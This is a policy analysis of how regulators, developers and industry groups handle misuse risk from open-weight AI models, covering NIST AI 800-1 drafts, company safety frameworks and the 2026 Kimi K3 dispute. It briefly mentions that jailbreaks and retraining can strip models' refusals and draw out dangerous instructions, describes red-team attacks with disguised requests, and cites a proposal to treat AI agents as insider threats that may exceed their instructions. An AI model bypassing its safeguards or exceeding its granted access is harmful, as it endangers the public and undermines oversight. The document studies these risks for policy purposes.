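The EU rules can reduce the misuse of open-weight models mainly before release, but they do not require the AI Office to approve the release. Under the code of practice, a company may send its safety report as late as the day it publishes the weights. If the office found a serious mistake the next day, it could fine the company up to $3 billion, but criminals who had downloaded the weights would still have them. The company must also notify the office once it knows that training will cross 10²⁵ operations. This notification is more useful because it may come months before release, when the office can still ask how the company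 tested the model with its refusals removed.

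## How developers and industry have responded

NIST took public comments on both drafts of AI 800-1, and comparing the drafts shows which requests it accepted. In 2024, industry groups mostly objected that NIST expected too much of a model's original developer. Researchers and advocacy groups more often wanted firmer commitments.

### What the commenters wanted

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, argued that developers who publish weights could not follow the advice in NIST's first draft on monitoring or withdrawing a model. It asked NIST to assign each task to whoever could best carry it out, to adopt NTIA's marginal-risk approach and to weigh models' benefits as well as their dangers. It also complained that NIST told developers to measure threat profiles without explaining how to write or rank them.

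SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, asked NIST in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for it. SIIA worried that voluntary guidance can become law. Colorado had already drawn on NIST's work in its AI law, so a regulator might require something nobody knew how to do. The worry is reasonable, but the label would also give developers an excuse to skip the hardest practices.

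In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for guidance suited to both open and closed models. It also warned that misuse could spread through networks of interacting AI agents.

Researchers at GovAI wanted NIST to say more clearly which models its guidelines covered. They counted at least 180 public models that met the size and training parts of the official definition, though they thought few, if any, posed serious risks. They proposed the most demanding guidelines for developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those developers would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Other developers could follow a lighter version of the guidelines.

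Both the alliance and GovAI thought open models needed different treatment because developers lose control of them after release. The alliance wanted NIST to drop duties that a developer can't perform after release, while GovAI wanted a more thorough assessment beforehand because a release can't be undone. NIST could have done both, but it did more of what the alliance wanted.

### What NIST changed

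NIST's 2025 draft is more useful and less strict than its 2024 draft. The table compares their wording.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a level of unacceptable risk for each threat profile | Match expected abilities to mitigations, taking the organisation's risk tolerance into account |
| A release that is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
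| A model that no safeguard makes safe enough | Change the development plan, or don't develop the model at all | Change the plan, if necessary by delaying development |
| Open models | Consider when publishing weights is appropriate | Consider an API first; collect reports of misuse; work with hosting platforms |
| Other organisations | Important, but outside the document's focus | Examples of what eight groups can do |
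| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence along with other factors |
| Sharing information about risk management | Give it to independent recipients who can disclose failings publicly | Share it as appropriate, to advance safety science |

NIST's announcement of the second draft listed the additions but not the commitments NIST had softened. It also highlighted marginal risk, but this was a smaller change than it seemed, because NIST had already told developers in the first draft to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker. The second draft uses the term "marginal risk" and applies the idea to the whole document.

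NIST also added three appendices, on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cybersecurity. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse addresses part of the alliance's complaint about threat profiles by separating states from three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers need detailed profiles mainly when a model might extend the abilities "available to malicious actors". Under that wording, an open-weight model could need a detailed profile even if a well-protected closed model is more capable.

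The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The new material on open models, marginal risk and the supply chain supports this claim, although other groups had made similar requests. NIST did not narrow the definition, ask for safety cases or add SIIA's label. It even stopped calling its objectives "aspirational" and called them targets, though it acknowledged in a footnote that the science may not yet allow developers to reach some of them.

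Several groups then asked NIST to restore or strengthen what it had loosened. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommended that companies decide how much risk is unacceptable before they measure it, because a developer that sees the results first can choose a limit its model already meets. The group also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, and requested examples of release strategies for different degrees of openness.

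Besides requesting independent experts, CDT asked NIST to encourage monitoring that shows developers only anonymous, combined data about what users ask. This would protect privacy, but a developer would still need to look at individual accounts to stop an attacker.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) suggested treating an AI agent as a possible insider threat, since it might exceed its instructions while using access its owner gave it. The institute also proposed a new practice of studying which misuse escaped detection and why. NIST has not published another draft, so it has not yet answered these proposals.

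### What would stop a release

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Anthropic and ten other companies promised to publish their own frameworks for managing severe risks. Nvidia joined later. The table lists the main stopping rule in each company's framework and the date of the version cited.

| Developer | What would stop a release | Treatment of published weights |
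|---|---|---|
| Meta (February 2025) | A model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack stays inside the company until mitigations lower the risk; if it would uniquely enable one, development stops | The same risk levels |
| Google (September 2025) | A model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs an approved safety case | No separate level; Google tests its open-weight Gemma models individually |
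| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release | No separate level, but OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be harmful before testing it |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Development and deployment pause if Microsoft can't adequately reduce a risk | No separate level; the framework covers only its most capable models |
| Nvidia (2025) | Controls become stricter as a model's risk score rises | Some controls work only in Nvidia's own services |
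| Mistral | The EU code, which it signed, requires a decision on whether risks are acceptable | Safeguards must suit the planned release |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Stronger abilities call for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do | Not applicable, since it publishes no weights |

None of these companies sets a lower danger threshold for models with published weights, but the same threshold can be much harder to meet without a service around the model. OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT Agent despite rating it High in biology, because it judged the safeguards around the service sufficient. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, it checked that the model stayed below High even after retraining. A closed model can therefore have more dangerous underlying capabilities than an open-weight model and still qualify for release.

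Google has relied partly on marginal risk to justify releasing model weights. In its 2024 report on the first Gemma models, it acknowledged that releasing weights is irreversible, but expected a negligible effect on overall risk because stronger systems were already available. This baseline moves as new systems are released. A year later, Google ran extra tests of whether Gemma 3 could help people make harmful substances, because the model was better at science, and reported a low risk.

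The effect of Meta's rule depends on whether the assessors count safeguards that users can remove. If they do, and refusal training lowers a model from high risk to moderate, the rule would allow its release, and someone could soon undo the training. Nvidia's limits on how customers can fine-tune frontier models in its own software have a similar weakness, because they don't affect people who have downloaded the weights.

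Anthropic's strictest safeguards include protecting weights from theft, so a model that requires those safeguards could not be open-weight. The company's framework does not cover how to publish a dangerous model safely, because Anthropic has never tried to publish one that way.

### What Chinese developers disclose

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published much less about misuse. DeepSeek made R1's weights available to download in January 2025 and published a safety evaluation that September, in the *Nature* version of its report. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as about equal to GPT-4o's and said that external filters improved safety. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could draw out dangerous instructions and that further training could weaken the model's protections.

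Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes automated attacks made with Promptfoo, a public testing tool. The company disguised harmful requests in several ways and compared K2's resistance with that of DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 contains only a few sentences about safety.

These tests cover the models as released, so they can help a business choose a chatbot but reveal little about what an attacker could do by retraining a model.

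### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot released K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July, which gave officials 11 days before the planned release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind website-coding tests, at roughly 40% lower cost.

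US officials first responded with accusations of copying. Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open Sources Kimi K3 as US China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Fable. A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that if the government confirmed theft, it could impose sanctions or add Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

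China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied the charge and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Developers in both countries do commonly use it, but that doesn't answer the charge, since distillation can still involve fraudulent accounts.

Truth on the Market points out that the government's complaint concerned fraudulent access to services and smuggled chips, not open weights. If Moonshot had copied Fable but kept K3 closed, the alleged theft would have been the same, but the danger from private copies would have been much smaller. Attackers would have gained just as much from published weights if Moonshot had copied nothing.

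Moonshot published K3's weights. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, for the argument that a ban on using them would have raised legal difficulties, because courts might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information. The article adds that the government could more easily restrict a US company that needs a contract with Moonshot to sell access to K3. With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 is too large for most users to run without such a host.

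Some politicians wanted to go beyond the copying dispute. On 30 July, Senator Tom Cotton urged the Commerce Department to counter American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) had thought it almost certain that the government would add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, but by September sanctions were still under discussion.

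### The industry letter

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 28 July, 132 organisations had signed, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 by early August.

The signatories made the familiar economic case that open weights give start-ups cheaper access, increase competition and reduce dependence on one supplier. On security, they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also said closed models could be single points of failure and can break in ways outsiders can't see.

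The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a product a company can recall, but published weights cannot be recalled, so the evidence would come too late. Tests before release can show that a model is dangerous before it harms anyone. The signatories supported rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, but did not propose making either compulsory.

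The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique and asks the government to pursue unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot. This omission helped companies with different interests sign the same text, which readers could take as a defence of Chinese models, of American models that might replace them, or of both.

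The new Little Tech Association, representing nearly 200 start-ups, wrote to President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Its members included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The association warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (The Next Web, *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*). It asked for targeted safeguards instead (The Standard, *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open*).

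The start-ups' warning deserves some weight because they knew their own costs better than officials did. But they could switch to American open-weight models if good enough ones existed. The number of companies that would fail therefore depends on how much worse or more expensive the substitutes are, and an advocacy letter is a poor source for that estimate.

### The case against relying on open weights

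Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the main safety argument in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), four days after K3's launch. He wrote that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies can block requests and check customers' identities. He argued that this assumption would no longer hold if a model as strong as K3 were published, although he also expected many benefits.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, warned that if open-weight models became dominant, one probable result was "full AI communism", in which governments would provide AI as a public service. He considered that future dystopian. A critic quotes the passage in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*.

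The reasoning behind this fear is economic. Suppose a closed model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until an open-weight model matches it four months later. If the income then disappeared, the developer would lose $2 billion and investors might refuse to fund the next model, in which case the state would be the obvious alternative source of funding.

But income rarely disappears at once, because customers also pay for convenience, support and newer models. Companies can also earn money from open weights by selling hosting, chips or applications. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* summarises the contrary view that open models, like generic medicines, limit what the leading developers can charge. The comparison partly supports Ball, since patents usually give drug companies years to recover their costs before generics arrive. His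 warning is about who will pay for AI, and it offers little guidance on preventing misuse.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Ball as personally supportive of open models but cites his employer as one reason for caution, since many commentators benefit if people underestimate the best open models. Interconnects AI signed the industry letter, so the same caution applies in the other direction.

### Anthropic's answer

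Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI lab that had declined to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or a foreign army.

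He supported three other measures:

- stricter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling;
- action against large-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

Amodei also disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence might take years. He has a point about biology, which has no obvious counterpart to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during a security breach. He wanted each model tested to settle the question.

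Amodei did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails testing, whereas MacCarthy wants the government to be able to ban a model that fails its review. Amodei said testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. The United States had not adopted the principle even at home, since the testing framework reported in August exempted American open-weight models.

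### What they said and what they did

All the main participants had money at stake, as this table shows.

| Participant | Position in summer 2026 | What it has done | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Publishes its Nemotron models | Wider use of AI sells more chips |
| Microsoft | Helped lead the letter | Publishes small Phi models | Sells cloud computing and software |
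| Meta | Signed at the start | Published Muse Spark 1.2 but kept Muse Wonder closed | Gains from cheaper AI and from others building on its models |
| Google | Signed late | Publishes Gemma but keeps its best Gemini models closed | Sells both closed models and cloud computing |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Published gpt-oss but keeps its best models closed | Depends on sales of closed models |
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban but did not sign | Publishes no weights | Depends on sales of closed models |
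| Moonshot | Denied nothing and promised nothing in the letter, which it did not sign | Published K3 | Sells access to its models |

OpenAI's position changed the most. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, and OpenAI was not among the letter's first signatories. It signed a few days later, but the letter does not commit it to publishing a model, testing one or keeping one available. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* had observed that leading closed developers would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI's signature is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted a crackdown, but its releases are better evidence of how far it supports openness.

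Anthropic's proposals also serve its own interests. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese competitors that undercut its prices, and open-weight developers would find a demanding safety test harder to pass than closed developers would. Amodei denies that he aims to protect the business, and his rejection of a ban supports that denial, since a ban would have been the simplest way to protect it.

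Moonshot also has commercial reasons to publish its weights. An analyst interviewed in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that doing so lets a company with too few chips spread its influence, because other companies can run its models on their own computers. The company has investors to consider too, and Zvi's *On Kimi K3* cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot told them it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months.

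A company's commercial interest in open weights helps predict how long it will support them, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong. daily.dev reports that Alibaba increasingly offers models only through its API, and that Moonshot and Mistral have added restrictive conditions to their licences. These conditions can protect a developer's income but, like other licence terms, do little to prevent misuse.
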